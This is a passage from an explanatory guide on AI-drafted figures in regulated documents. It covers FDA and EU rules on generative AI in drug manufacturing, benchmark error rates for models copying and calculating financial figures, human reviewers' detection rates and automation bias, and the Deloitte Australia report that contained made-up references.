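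Lawyers have mostly read the letter as conditional permission to draft with AI. Kalie Richardson, an attorney quoted by Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, didn't get the impression that FDA objects to drafting with AI. In her view, the problem was that nobody reviewed the output and nobody at the firm knew enough about GMP to recognise a wrong answer. Section 211.25 already requires people to have the education, training or experience for the work they do, and a reviewer who learned the rules from the same tool that wrote the draft has no independent knowledge to check it against.

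Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026) recommends more than the letter requires, including audit trails showing that reviewers actively found and fixed gaps in AI-generated content. This is sensible advice, since such a record could distinguish a real review from a quick signature, but the article presents documented oversight only as best practice.

The letter dealt with specifications, procedures and production records. FDA also objected to Purolea's labels, because they offered relief from shingles and genital herpes and the products had no approved applications, but it didn't connect those labels with AI. Applying the letter to prescribing information is therefore an inference. Section 201.56 supports it by requiring an accurate text whoever drafts it, human or AI, and FDA would be unlikely to accept "the AI wrote it" as an excuse for a wrong dose after rejecting much the same excuse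 from Purolea. However, section 211.22(c) is about how a company makes a drug, and in many companies the quality unit has little to do with writing the dosing section. A company could follow the letter exactly in its factory and still have no rule about who checks its AI-drafted prescribing information.

### The European Union's draft Annex 22

In July 2025, European regulators proposed a stricter rule in a draft of Annex 22, a six-page addition on AI to the EU's GMP guide. Its central instruction on generative AI and large language models is that "such models should not be used in critical GMP applications" (quoted in Drapeau, 2026, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*). Critical applications are those that affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The draft would allow only models that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same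 input.

For other work, companies could use generative AI as long as qualified staff took responsibility for confirming that its output was suitable. The draft leaves unclear whether a language model may write a specification. This looks like a critical use, because a specification affects product quality, but a company might answer that the quality unit makes the decision when it approves the final text. On the stricter reading, a European plant could not do what FDA would allow Purolea to do with a proper review. The annex also matters to manufacturers elsewhere that export to the EU, since they must meet EU GMP rules. It covers manufacturing, not the writing of prescribing information.

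Several clauses deal with how much human checking a permitted model needs. When a model gives input to a human decision and the company has tested the model less thoroughly, the company should describe the operator's responsibility and monitor the operator's performance, as it would for any manual process. People may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model. A model with less evidence behind it therefore needs more review, much as in FDA's paragraph on computer systems.

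The draft would also require a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A company can judge this only if it knows how often its staff make mistakes. If staff miscopy 1 figure in 200, for example, a tool that miscopies 1 in 150 would fail. Drapeau believes that most organisations have never measured their staff's error rate. He offers no data, and he is a consultant who advises drug makers on AI, but he is very likely right.

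The consultation closed in October 2025, and many comments criticized the ban. At an industry conference in April 2026, an official of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reported that the review of comments was complete. According to Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, one of the most significant themes was that the annex shouldn't prohibit specific technologies outright. Many commenters wanted the rules to depend on how a technology is used, the risks of that use and the controls around it.

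Regulators have good technical reasons for their caution. A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. The supplier can change a hosted model without the drug company noticing, so last year's test results may describe a model that no longer exists. A model's confidence scores measure how likely the words are, not whether a figure is correct. And a company that tests a model on old batch records can't easily prove that similar documents weren't in the training data.

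Drapeau accepts all this but points out that GMP has always relied on people, who also vary from day to day. Companies manage this variation by training people, writing procedures, monitoring performance and naming someone who is accountable. He proposes qualifying a particular person to use a particular version of a system for one defined task, and reassessing if any of the three changes. He concedes that the main weakness of the comparison is that a reviewer sees only the finished text and has to catch errors that leave no trace in it.

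The argument about identical outputs matters less for drafted figures than either side suggests. A model that always gives the same answer can give the same wrong strength every time. The patient is protected because someone can check a copied strength against its source document, however the model arrived at the number. This check doesn't help with an AI estimate, such as a projected shelf life.

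EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to look for an alternative to the ban. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, written before the workshop, reported that the agency was reassessing its position and wanted expert advice on guardrails, human oversight and risk-based approaches. The first day was public, and the drafting group met privately on the second. Drapeau checked the official pages on 11 August and found no final annex, so the July 2025 ban was still the published position. The inspectors' work plan aimed to give the European Commission a final text in the fourth quarter of 2026, and the ban remains a proposal until the Commission adopts one.

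### AI in drug applications

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a separate proposal covering AI whose results companies use to support an application. FDA issued it as a draft on 7 January 2025, and it was still a draft in August 2026. By then, high-level turnover at the agency had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Anyone looking for a final version may need to search for both "Artificial Intelligence" and "Super Intelligence", because FDA (2026) has switched to the second term.

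The draft sets out seven steps for establishing a model's credibility, meaning how far its output can be trusted for a stated purpose. FDA calls that purpose the context of use. The company first defines the question the model will help answer and the model's role in answering it. It then assesses the risk. A model that alone determines a dose needs stronger evidence than one whose output the company also confirms in the laboratory. The company plans how to test the model, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that purpose. FDA describes this process as a "risk-based credibility assessment framework" (quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, 2025).

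Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the draft framework covers only models that support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes AI that a company uses for operational efficiency, such as writing a submission, provided that the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

If a model analyses stability tests and projects a shelf life of 24 months, the company is using it to support a decision about quality, and the seven steps apply. If a chatbot then copies that figure into the application, it is helping with the writing. But if it copies 36 months instead, patients could take degraded tablets, and the company could hardly argue that the use had no bearing on safety. A careful company would still check the copied figure rather than rely on the exclusion.

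FDA and EMA have also agreed on ten principles for using AI in drug development, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported on 14 January in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*. The agencies ask companies to consider these principles, which include taking a risk-based approach throughout a product's life and following current AI standards. The principles don't specify how many people should check a dose.

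In its 2024 reflection paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines, EMA expects companies to closely supervise any AI they use to draft product information, the EU's equivalent of prescribing information. It also expects them to have a quality review to make sure the text is factually correct before they submit it, because language models can produce plausible but wrong or incomplete text. The paper is not binding and lets companies choose the method of review. FDA's Purolea letter applies the same principle, but only to manufacturing documents.

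Some figures now reach patients without appearing on any fixed label. On 20 October 2026, FDA issued final guidance on software that drug companies offer alongside their medicines, such as an app that tells a patient when to take the next dose. According to Akin's *FDA Finalizes Guidance On Prescription Drug Use-Related Software* (2026), the agency treats whatever this software shows a patient, caregiver or clinician as prescription drug labeling, even if the software isn't a medical device. FDA requires some of this labeling and classes the rest as promotional. If a company built such an app on a language model that wrote a new answer each time, it would be giving patients drug labeling that nobody had read beforehand.

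## Estimate how often AI-drafted figures are wrong

The formula for residual errors starts with the error rate, p, but no public test measures it for a company's own quarterly report or drug label. The closest tests use questions about US financial filings and spreadsheets. In these tests, leading models from 2025 and early 2026 got about 3 to 9 percent of simple lookups wrong and, without a calculator, a quarter to two thirds of the harder spreadsheet calculations. The newest models rarely miscopy digits but still attach correct digits to the wrong period, unit or company.

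### What a published rate counts

The rate per figure, p, is the share of numbers that are wrong. In a rate per question, one answer can contain several numbers, such as an average for each of eight funds. A rate per document counts a document as wrong if any figure in it is wrong.

The error rate per figure and the error rate per table can look very different for the same tool. Suppose a tool gets 1 percent of figures wrong, independently of each other. A table of 48 figures, like the one in Lyft's release, would then contain at least one error 38 percent of the time. The vendor could truthfully advertise 99 percent accuracy even though more than a third of a customer's tables would be wrong.

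### Copying and calculating: FAITH

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to drafting a management discussion. In *FAITH*, they took annual reports that S&P 500 companies filed in 2024, picked ten sentences at random from each management discussion and blanked out one number at a time. The model had to restore the number using the report's tables, the sentence introducing each table, the sentences before and after the blank, and a hint about whether to give a percentage or an amount. Each figure is scored separately, and rounding differences don't count as errors. The models wrote out their reasoning, but the paper mentions no calculator or code tool.

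Many numbers in a management discussion can't be worked out from its tables. To remove them, the researchers asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether each blank was answerable, and kept only those that all three said were. This left 2,406 figures from 453 companies. In a pilot with human experts, 11 of the 287 figures that all three models accepted were unanswerable, so a few of the measured errors are probably faults in the test. But the same three models were then tested on the remaining figures, so the filter may have lowered their error rates by removing figures they would have got wrong.

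The test covered sixteen models, from the paid services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to small open models that a company can run itself. Overall accuracy ranged from 95.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 15.2 percent for Gemma 3 12B, one of the small ones. The table gives the percentage of figures that three of the best models restored correctly.

| What the figure required | Figures | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
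|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying one cell | 1,606 | 97.0 | 91.8 | 91.1 |
| Comparing one item across periods or categories | 635 | 82.6 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Combining two items | 135 | 94.1 | 96.3 | 77.8 |
| Three or more items, or several steps | 10 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 30.0 |
| All figures | 2,406 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 89.2 |

The 82.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 looks like a misprint, because the value would have to be about 96 to fit the model's overall score. The four groups add up to 2,386 figures, not 2,406. Apparently no model restored the other 20, which left them without a group.

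Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as the reasoning gets more complex. The drop is clear for GPT-4.1 but much less clear for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did better at combining two items than at copying one. They warn that even the best models fail 10 to 20 percent of the most complex calculations, but this estimate is based on one or two wrong answers out of ten. With nine right out of ten, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 60 to 98 percent. In the pilot, where experts sorted the 300 figures by hand, all three models did worst on the most complex group, but that group had only eight figures.

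In one of the hard cases, two models gave a wrong figure that most readers would have no reason to question. A property fund had bought 90 percent of a venture, which then paid $62.1 million for a shopping centre, and the missing figure was the price of the fund's stake. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered $55.9 million, which is 90 percent of $62.1 million, but they left out the venture's debt. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out from a table that the debt was nearly $40 million, subtracted it from $62.1 million and took 90 percent of the rest, which gave the correct $20.2 million.

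Many of the errors were in the units. Gemini 2.5 Pro restored the number correctly 97.8 percent of the time but the unit only 93.1 percent, so a company that adds units automatically might see fewer errors. Llama 3.3 70B often dropped "million" or "billion". Correcting that mistake would have raised its accuracy from 37.0 to 57.7 percent.

### Working across a complex spreadsheet

Figures for a report often come from a workbook, where the right cell is harder to find than in a printed table. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten model configurations, with about 500 questions each, on 24 synthetic spreadsheets based on eight real ones from private equity funds. The models had no code tool and received the spreadsheets as plain text, without borders, merged cells or bold type for subtotals.

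Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 82.4 percent. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both with extended reasoning, scored just over 80 percent. Together, the three models answered 93.6 percent of simple lookups correctly, but only 76.2 percent of questions that needed a total, average or maximum. They were right on 66.7 percent of counting questions and 33.3 percent of questions that needed a median ratio for each fund. On the largest file, which covered 152 companies, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 55 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 82 percent.

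These rates are per question, and the marking was lenient. A number within 5 percent of the right answer could pass, so the 4 percent error in the SEC's example of a material misstatement could have counted as correct. An answer with several parts could sometimes pass with a quarter of them wrong.

The calculation scores are a poor guide to how a tool that can run code would perform, since a spreadsheet formula computes a median correctly if its inputs are right. Four of the five best models answered every question about a single company's enterprise value correctly. Ravnik and colleagues therefore suggest having the model extract the values, one row at a time, and using ordinary software for the calculations. They didn't test this design. It would remove most arithmetic errors, but an incorrectly extracted value would still produce a wrong result.

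### Newer models: the right digits with the wrong meaning

A later study, *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026), examined the errors that remain when software does the arithmetic. It tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 540 questions over 2,163 documents from the SEC's filing database. Each model wrote search queries, picked out figures and chose formulas, and the test software ran the searches and calculations. The researchers checked three things separately for every numerical claim: whether the digits and arithmetic matched the source, whether the number meant what the model claimed, and whether the cited source was authoritative and supported both the number and its claimed meaning.

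The models rarely miscopied a number. Depending on the model, 67.5 to 81.8 percent of the claims that failed at least one check had correct digits or arithmetic but the wrong meaning. GPT-6 Astra gave the investment group Point72's stake in a games company as 256 shares, but that was the holding of one firm in the group, which held 2,854,645 in total. Claude Opus 5.5 turned $542 into "$0.54 million" because it treated a column in dollars as thousands. DeepSeek's model took Microsoft's debt due within a year from a first-quarter report and presented it as the year-end figure.

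Those percentages are shares of the failures, not of all figures, so they can't be used as p. They are also skewed towards unusual material, since 420 of the questions concern investors' shareholdings and executives' deferred pay, where the rules for reading a number are often not printed beside it. Some errors came from the search step, which in a separate trial with standard queries found everything needed for only 57 percent of the questions.

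Small models make similar mistakes on ordinary financial statements. A company may use them to keep unpublished results on its own computers. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, gave ten open models three pages of a recent filing at a time and asked for one figure, with a word-for-word quotation as evidence. Depending on the model, between 17.1 and 82.7 percent of the answers were correct and properly quoted. Some of the other answers had the right figure but a bad quotation, so their share overstates how often the figures were wrong. Of the wrong figures that came with a genuine quotation containing them, 57 percent had the wrong scale or unit and 30 percent came from another period or column of the correct line.

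The models' accuracy varied widely depending on where a figure appeared. On average, they were right on 79.2 percent of current figures in the main statements, 46.0 percent of business segment figures and 41.4 percent of numbers in running text.

Scores for complete analyst tasks are lower still. The best result on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* at the end of October 2026 was 65.40 percent, by Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Opus 4.7 led the previous version, *Finance Agent v1.1*, in May with 64.37 percent, but the tests differ, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure progress. About a third of tasks failed in each case, but that isn't the share of figures that were wrong. *BigFinanceBench* (2026) reports calculation scores of 84.1 to 87.6 percent for nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but it grades answers against detailed rubrics, so those scores aren't rates per figure either.

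Error rates go out of date quickly. GPT-4o from 2024 scored 54.1 percent on FinSheet-Bench, which is almost no guide to a tool bought today. FAITH's models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released several successors. NumTrace is already behind too, because it did not test Claude Fable 5.2, which led the general index of Vals AI by 16 November 2026. FAITH's error rates for copying are therefore probably too high for the best current models, but newer models clearly still confuse periods, units and entities.

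### Figures with no source at all

An error rate for copied figures doesn't count figures that a model invents because a report would normally contain them. Nandula included 125 questions whose answers were not in the pages supplied. The ten models correctly replied "not found" to between 78 and 100 percent of these questions, so the worst model invented an answer to about 22 percent of them.

Extra training on financial text can make a model much more prone to inventing figures. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small general model, one on financial writing alone and the other on financial writing, questions and answers, and calculations. Each version summarised 240 texts, including 80 excerpts from real annual reports. Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts, so faithful summaries of them would contain none either.

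The researchers sorted invented content into three levels by how hard it is to detect. The percentages below are shares of summaries, not of figures, and one summary can count at more than one level.

| Level | What the summary contains | Original model | Financial writing | Writing, questions and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | An invented amount with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4 | 82.5 | 90.8 |
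| Covert-explicit | An invented amount without a currency, such as "3.3 billion" | 3.3 | 34.6 | 45.8 |
| Covert-implicit | An unsupported claim that implies a quantity, such as "maintained stable debt levels" | 17.9 | 3.8 | 13.3 |

Most of the flags on the original model's output were false alarms, raised on faithful copying or paraphrase. The detector also missed nearly half of the covert cases that two human annotators agreed on, so the true rates at the covert levels are probably higher. The paper's abstract gives 98 percent for overt inventions by the last model, but its detailed results support 90.8 percent.

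In one example, the source said a company's data centre revenue had grown 142 percent but gave no dollar amounts. The version trained on financial writing reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13 percent and operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million. It had learned what a financial summary usually contains and made up the missing figures. The version with extra training wrote "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries, whatever the source.

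Training on calculations did not fix this. A version trained only on calculations got 32 percent of 50 sums right to within 1 percent, while the original model got none. But the version trained on calculations as well as the other material invented more than the version trained on the other material alone. To check whether the larger amount of training was the cause, Li and Liu gave another version the same amount using only financial writing. That version invented less, doing so in 64.6 percent of summaries, but it also got stuck repeating sentences on the synthetic texts, which weakens the comparison.

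This was a small model from 2023 with a few thousand training examples, and its rates don't describe the leading commercial models. The study still gives buyers good reason to distrust the label "trained for finance" until the tool has been tested on documents with missing figures.

### What to put in the formula

| Task | Test | Counted per | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a figure from a table into a sentence | Zhang and colleagues, three of the best models | Figure | 3 to 9 percent |
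| Calculate from two items | Same | Figure | 4 to 22 percent |
| Look up a value in a spreadsheet | Ravnik and colleagues, top three models | Question | 6 percent |
| Total, average or maximum from a spreadsheet | Same | Question | 24 percent |
| Median ratio for each fund | Same | Question | 67 percent |
| Summarise without inventing currency amounts | Li and Liu, two finance-trained small models | Summary | 83 to 91 percent |

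As far as the papers describe, none of these models had a calculator or code tool. At the lowest overall error rate in FAITH, 4.4 percent, a long draft report with 2,000 figures would contain 88 wrong ones. If automatic checks caught half of them and reviewers caught 60 percent of the rest, about 18 would remain, compared with 4 at the 1 percent error rate assumed earlier.

A company with no measurements of its own might plan on an error rate of 1 to 5 percent for copied figures if it uses a leading model and supplies the right source documents. That range is a guess informed by these tests. It shouldn't be used for calculated figures unless software does the arithmetic, and it doesn't cover estimates, which often have no single correct value to score against.

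### Doses, strengths and side-effect rates

These benchmarks contain no tablet strengths, doses or side-effect percentages, so they can't supply p for a drug label. The relevant test asks the model for the strength, the dose or the percentage of patients affected, and scores the number together with its unit and the group of patients it applies to. Accuracy at classifying label text is no substitute. A vendor could report 95 percent accuracy at sorting side effects by organ system, and the customer would still not know how often the tool turns 0.25 mg into 2.5 mg, because a model might do that sorting without writing a number.

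The types of error found in finance probably also occur in drug labels. A table of trial results usually has one column for the drug and another for placebo. If headache affected 12 percent of patients on the drug and 9 percent on placebo, a model that reads the correct row but the wrong column will report 9 percent for the drug. Nandula's models made the same mistake with quarters and segments. A model can also copy every digit of a dose correctly but report a dose per kilogram as a total dose.

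AI-drafted figures could be wrong more or less often in drug labels than in financial reports. Labels are shorter than annual reports and repeat their most important numbers, which may help a model. But they also contain similar-looking doses for adults, children and patients with kidney disease, which a model may confuse. A drug company has to measure the error rate on its own labels. It should report tenfold errors separately from the average, because a single one can cause serious harm.

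### Why a benchmark rate doesn't transfer

The same model can score much higher on one set of documents than on another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 30.6 percent in FAITH and 66.1 percent in Nandula's test, although both used US company filings. Within FAITH, GPT-4.1 nano scored 31.3 percent on the pilot reports from nine companies and 70.0 percent on the larger set.

Layout alone can greatly affect accuracy. Two of the FinSheet-Bench files came from the same spreadsheet, with about a third of the rows removed at random and the columns arranged differently. Average accuracy was 55.2 percent on one and 86.2 percent on the other.

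The score also depends on the mix of figures. By Nandula's averages, the same model and prompt would score about 72 percent on a document with 80 percent of its figures from the main statements and 20 percent from running text, but 49 percent if those proportions were reversed.

A test may also give the model the right pages, which in practice a search tool has to find. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), average accuracy across twenty models fell from 77.9 to 12.0 percent when the search tool failed to supply enough of the source. Public filings may be in a model's training data, which could help it with last year's revenue but not with a quarter the company hasn't published.

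### Building a local test set

A company can estimate its tool's error rate by running it on past documents whose correct figures it already knows. A finance team could use its last few quarterly reports, with the ledger extracts and schedules that support them. A drug company could use approved labels, with the supporting trial tables and specifications. The test conditions should match real work, including the search system, the prompt and the untidy spreadsheets.

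FAITH's method is a quick first test because it requires only a finished document with its numbers blanked out. Filling in blanks can't reveal omitted or extra figures, so a fuller test has the tool draft whole sections. The tester then compares every number in the draft with the correct value and checks the draft for missing figures against a list of required ones. Some inputs should lack a figure that the document would normally contain, to test whether the tool invents one.

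The correct values need checking as well. US filings carry machine-readable tags (XBRL) that record a figure's value, unit, scale and period. Nandula used these tags as his answer key, but his first three samples of 100 questions still had 13, 24 and 4 faulty ones, mostly because of their wording. A test with 4 percent faulty questions can't distinguish a tool error rate of 1 percent from one of 3 percent.

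Another problem with testing on published documents is that the model may have memorised their figures. The simplest solution is to test on a period whose figures are not yet public. Otherwise, the tester can change the numbers (Ravnik and colleagues multiplied them by random factors) and then recalculate every total so that the documents still make sense.

For each error, the tester should log the type of figure (copied, calculated or estimated), what went wrong (unit, scale, sign, period, source, arithmetic, invention or omission) and how serious it would have been. A broad label such as "calculation error" can mislead. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) argues that the official calculation-error rate in a contest on auditing company filings is not a count of arithmetic failures. If a model divides correctly but uses last year's revenue, the log should record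 a wrong period, because a better calculator wouldn't fix the error.

The tool that drafts the figures shouldn't also be used to check them. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI-built financial spreadsheets, found that the check flags Claude Opus 5 put in its spreadsheets were less reliable than those of other leading models.

Staff should take the same test so that their results can be compared with the model's, as the European Union's draft Annex 22 calls for. In the comparison of twenty models, the human baseline was 82.8 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored higher.

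The company should repeat the whole test after any change to the model, prompt, search system or settings. Switching on extended reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score on FinSheet-Bench from 57.7 to 80.4 percent, so an error rate measured with it on would no longer hold if the supplier switched it off. More reasoning can also lower scores. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 82.7 to 74.6 percent in Nandula's test, largely because it often ran out of its allotted space before answering. Where a supplier can change a hosted model without notice, the company should also rerun the test on a schedule. It should keep some of the test documents from whoever writes the prompts, or the prompts will gradually come to fit the test.

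The repeat run should compare types of error as well as totals. Suppose a tool gets 12 of 400 figures wrong, including 7 rounding slips and 1 scale error. After an update it gets 8 wrong, including 1 rounding slip and 4 scale errors. The error rate has fallen from 3 to 2 percent, but four figures are now out by a factor of a thousand. That is reason enough to delay the update and test again, even though the change could be due to chance and it takes far more than 400 figures to measure how often a rare error occurs.

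## Estimate how many wrong figures reviewers catch

A person who inspects a spreadsheet alone finds about 60 percent of its errors on average. Detection rates in experiments on proofreading and giving medicines are mostly between 50 and 80 percent. These are the best available values for the detection rate of human reviewers, d, but nearly all of them come from material that people wrote. Reviewers may well catch fewer errors in an AI draft, and a second reviewer helps less than multiplying the two reviewers' miss rates would suggest.

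### Errors in spreadsheets

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has collected much of this evidence. His 2016 paper, *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, cites nine experiments with over 1,000 participants in total, who found 60 percent of the errors on average. People are much better at getting a figure right than at noticing a wrong one, since they make mistakes in only 1 to 5 percent of simple tasks such as calculating or filling in a cell.

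Reviewers catch some kinds of error much more often than others. Aurigemma and Panko's *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) describes a 2004 experiment in which 65 people, with an average of almost seven years of spreadsheet experience, looked for 15 planted errors and found 37 percent of them. More than half noticed a formula that left out a variable, but only 32 percent noticed a mistyped number in the data, the planted error most like a miscopied figure in a report.

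Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Aurigemma and Panko therefore used 44 spreadsheets in which business students had made their own mistakes while projecting a company's income. Other students each inspected one spreadsheet, knowing it might contain no errors, and together they found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56 percent. They caught 69 percent of the errors in which the author had the right plan but entered it wrongly, and 48 percent of those in which the plan was wrong. The newest AI models mostly make something like the second kind of error, such as reporting a first-quarter debt as the year-end figure.

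Professionals do somewhat better. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008) tested 13 professionals, eight of them accountants, and 34 accounting and finance students on a spreadsheet with 42 planted errors. The table shows the percentage of errors each group corrected.

| Type of error | Number planted | Professionals | Students |
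|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 26 | 79 | 63 |
| Data entry, such as a negative value or a number typed as text | 8 | 68 | 63 |
| Breach of a company rule, such as overtime for someone not entitled to it | 4 | 85 | 65 |
| Clerical, such as a misspelling | 4 | 17 | 11 |
| All errors | 42 | 72 | 58 |

One of the errors was a formula that tested spending against a limit of 7,000 instead of 70,000, even though the instructions on the spreadsheet gave the correct number. Only 38 percent of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58 percent of the students. Nearly all the professionals looked at the formula twice, and none of them fixed it on the second look. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the logic easily and so didn't examine the number. Thirteen professionals is a small sample, but Lyft's reviewers also missed an extra zero.

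People who inspected more cells also corrected more errors. Coverage accounted for about 64 percent of the variation between participants in errors corrected, although this may be because careful people do both well. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) cites research on software inspection in which detection dropped sharply when the pace rose from 150 to 750 lines of code per hour. If 150 per hour is also a suitable pace for financial figures, which nobody seems to have tested, one reviewer would need about 13 hours to check a report with 2,000 of them.

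These participants were looking for faulty logic and odd entries, not doing a tie-out. A reviewer who compares each figure with a ledger might catch far more copying errors, while one who reads the draft without the ledger would probably catch far fewer.

### Proofreading, retyping and doses

Proofreaders catch 81 percent of simple spelling errors and 66 percent of more complex ones, according to Panko. Silent errors in figures are probably harder to catch than either.

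Clinical researchers have tested a better method for copied data called double entry, in which two people independently type in the same records and a third resolves any discrepancies (*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*). *Unreliable numbers* cites experiments in which checking by eye left 30 times as many errors as double entry. The typists' skill doesn't seem to matter much, and double entry is still better whether one person types everything twice or two people type it once each, according to *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, a paper on trials of a drug for intestinal worms.

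This suggests that the gain comes from not comparing two numbers by eye. A finance team could do the same by having someone type the figures from the ledger without seeing the AI draft, then using a spreadsheet to compare the two sets. This re-performance would catch a swapped digit, but not a figure that both the tool and the typist took from the wrong column.

*Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* reports a contrary result. It compared a data manager's mistakes over four successive phases of checking and correction, and the share of mistakes did not fall significantly. This is evidence that checking people's work doesn't teach them to make fewer errors, not that checking fails to find the errors they make.

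The nearest evidence for drug strengths is from hospitals. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors, 55 percent of participants noticed that a drug had the wrong strength or form. They were holding the medicine and taking part in a safety exercise, so a medical writer reviewing a long draft label may do worse.

### Why reviewers may catch fewer errors in AI drafts

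Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as giving the clearest estimate of the size of this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a standard score for how suspicious it looked. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested score that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

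Inexperienced radiologists scored 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Finance teams could come to trust a tool in the same way if it got everything right for two or three quarters.

These numbers don't transfer directly to financial figures or drug labels. Scoring a mammogram takes judgement, but a reviewer who finds $66.6 million in the ledger has little reason to defer to a draft that says $92.0 million. The danger is that she won't check the ledger at all. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that automation bias grows as answers get harder to verify. It also cites a simulated diagnosis study in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were unaided.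 AI explanations don't reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

People also miss rare things more often than common ones, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. Two psychologists at Duke University later found that the effect largely disappeared if people could take back a hasty answer, though it persisted in further experiments with harder images.

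If a tool gets 1 percent of figures wrong, reviewers will see 99 correct figures for every wrong one. Bishop and McDaid's participants had 42 errors to find in three worksheets, so they may have caught a larger share than reviewers would in a good AI draft. A more accurate tool is still worth having. Suppose a tool gets 80 of 2,000 figures wrong and reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors, leaving 32. If a better tool gets 20 wrong and bored reviewers catch only 45 percent, 11 remain.

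Anchoring is the tendency to make estimates closer to a number one has already seen. In 1981 the accounting researchers Edward Joyce and Gary Biddle asked two groups of auditors to estimate how many of every 1,000 companies had serious fraud by top managers. They first asked one group whether the number was above 10, and the other whether it was above 200. The first group's estimates averaged about 17, and the second group's about 43.

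Anchoring is most dangerous for estimated figures. If the draft puts the reserve for returned goods at $4.2 million, a manager who would have arrived at $5 million on her own may find $4.2 million reasonable. A reviewer checking a copied figure may search the ledger for the number in the draft and stop when she finds it, even if it belongs to another quarter.

Few experiments have tested any of this on text from language models, and possibly none has had accountants or auditors search an AI-drafted report for wrong figures. The evidence from medicine is mixed. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors who used a leading language model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong.

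In contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, also a randomised trial, provides good evidence that doctors seeing real patients don't just copy a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly tell the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. But these doctors also examined the patients themselves, which gave them a source of information that a reviewer with only the finished draft lacks. The trial also didn't measure how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught.

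### Deloitte Australia's report

The best-known case of AI errors in a professional firm's finished work is a report that Deloitte Australia wrote for the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. According to Newsday (2025), the department published the report in July 2025 and paid 440,000 Australian dollars (290,000 US dollars) for it, and Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee. Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, found the errors and alerted the media.

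The known errors were mainly in citations and quotations. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) described three academic references that do not exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. In the revised version, Deloitte deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, rewrote the reference list, corrected several typographic errors and disclosed that it had used a generative AI system. According to Fortune (2025), the firm maintained that the changes did not affect the report's "substantive content, findings, and recommendations".

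The case is therefore weak evidence about figures, and the press accounts don't describe how the report was reviewed before Deloitte delivered it. But a made-up reference is easier to catch than a wrong number, because anyone can search for the title. If the firm left more than a dozen made-up references unchecked, it would be optimistic to assume that its reviewers traced every number to a source.

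Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that firms must review AI output as if an intern or new hire had prepared it. That is a sensible minimum, but a manager can ask an intern where a number came from, and an unsure intern will often admit it.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each catch 60 percent of the wrong figures, so each misses 40 percent. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing and 40 percent still get through. For cases in between, the share that both miss is:

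**Missed by both = (1 − d)² + r · d · (1 − d)**

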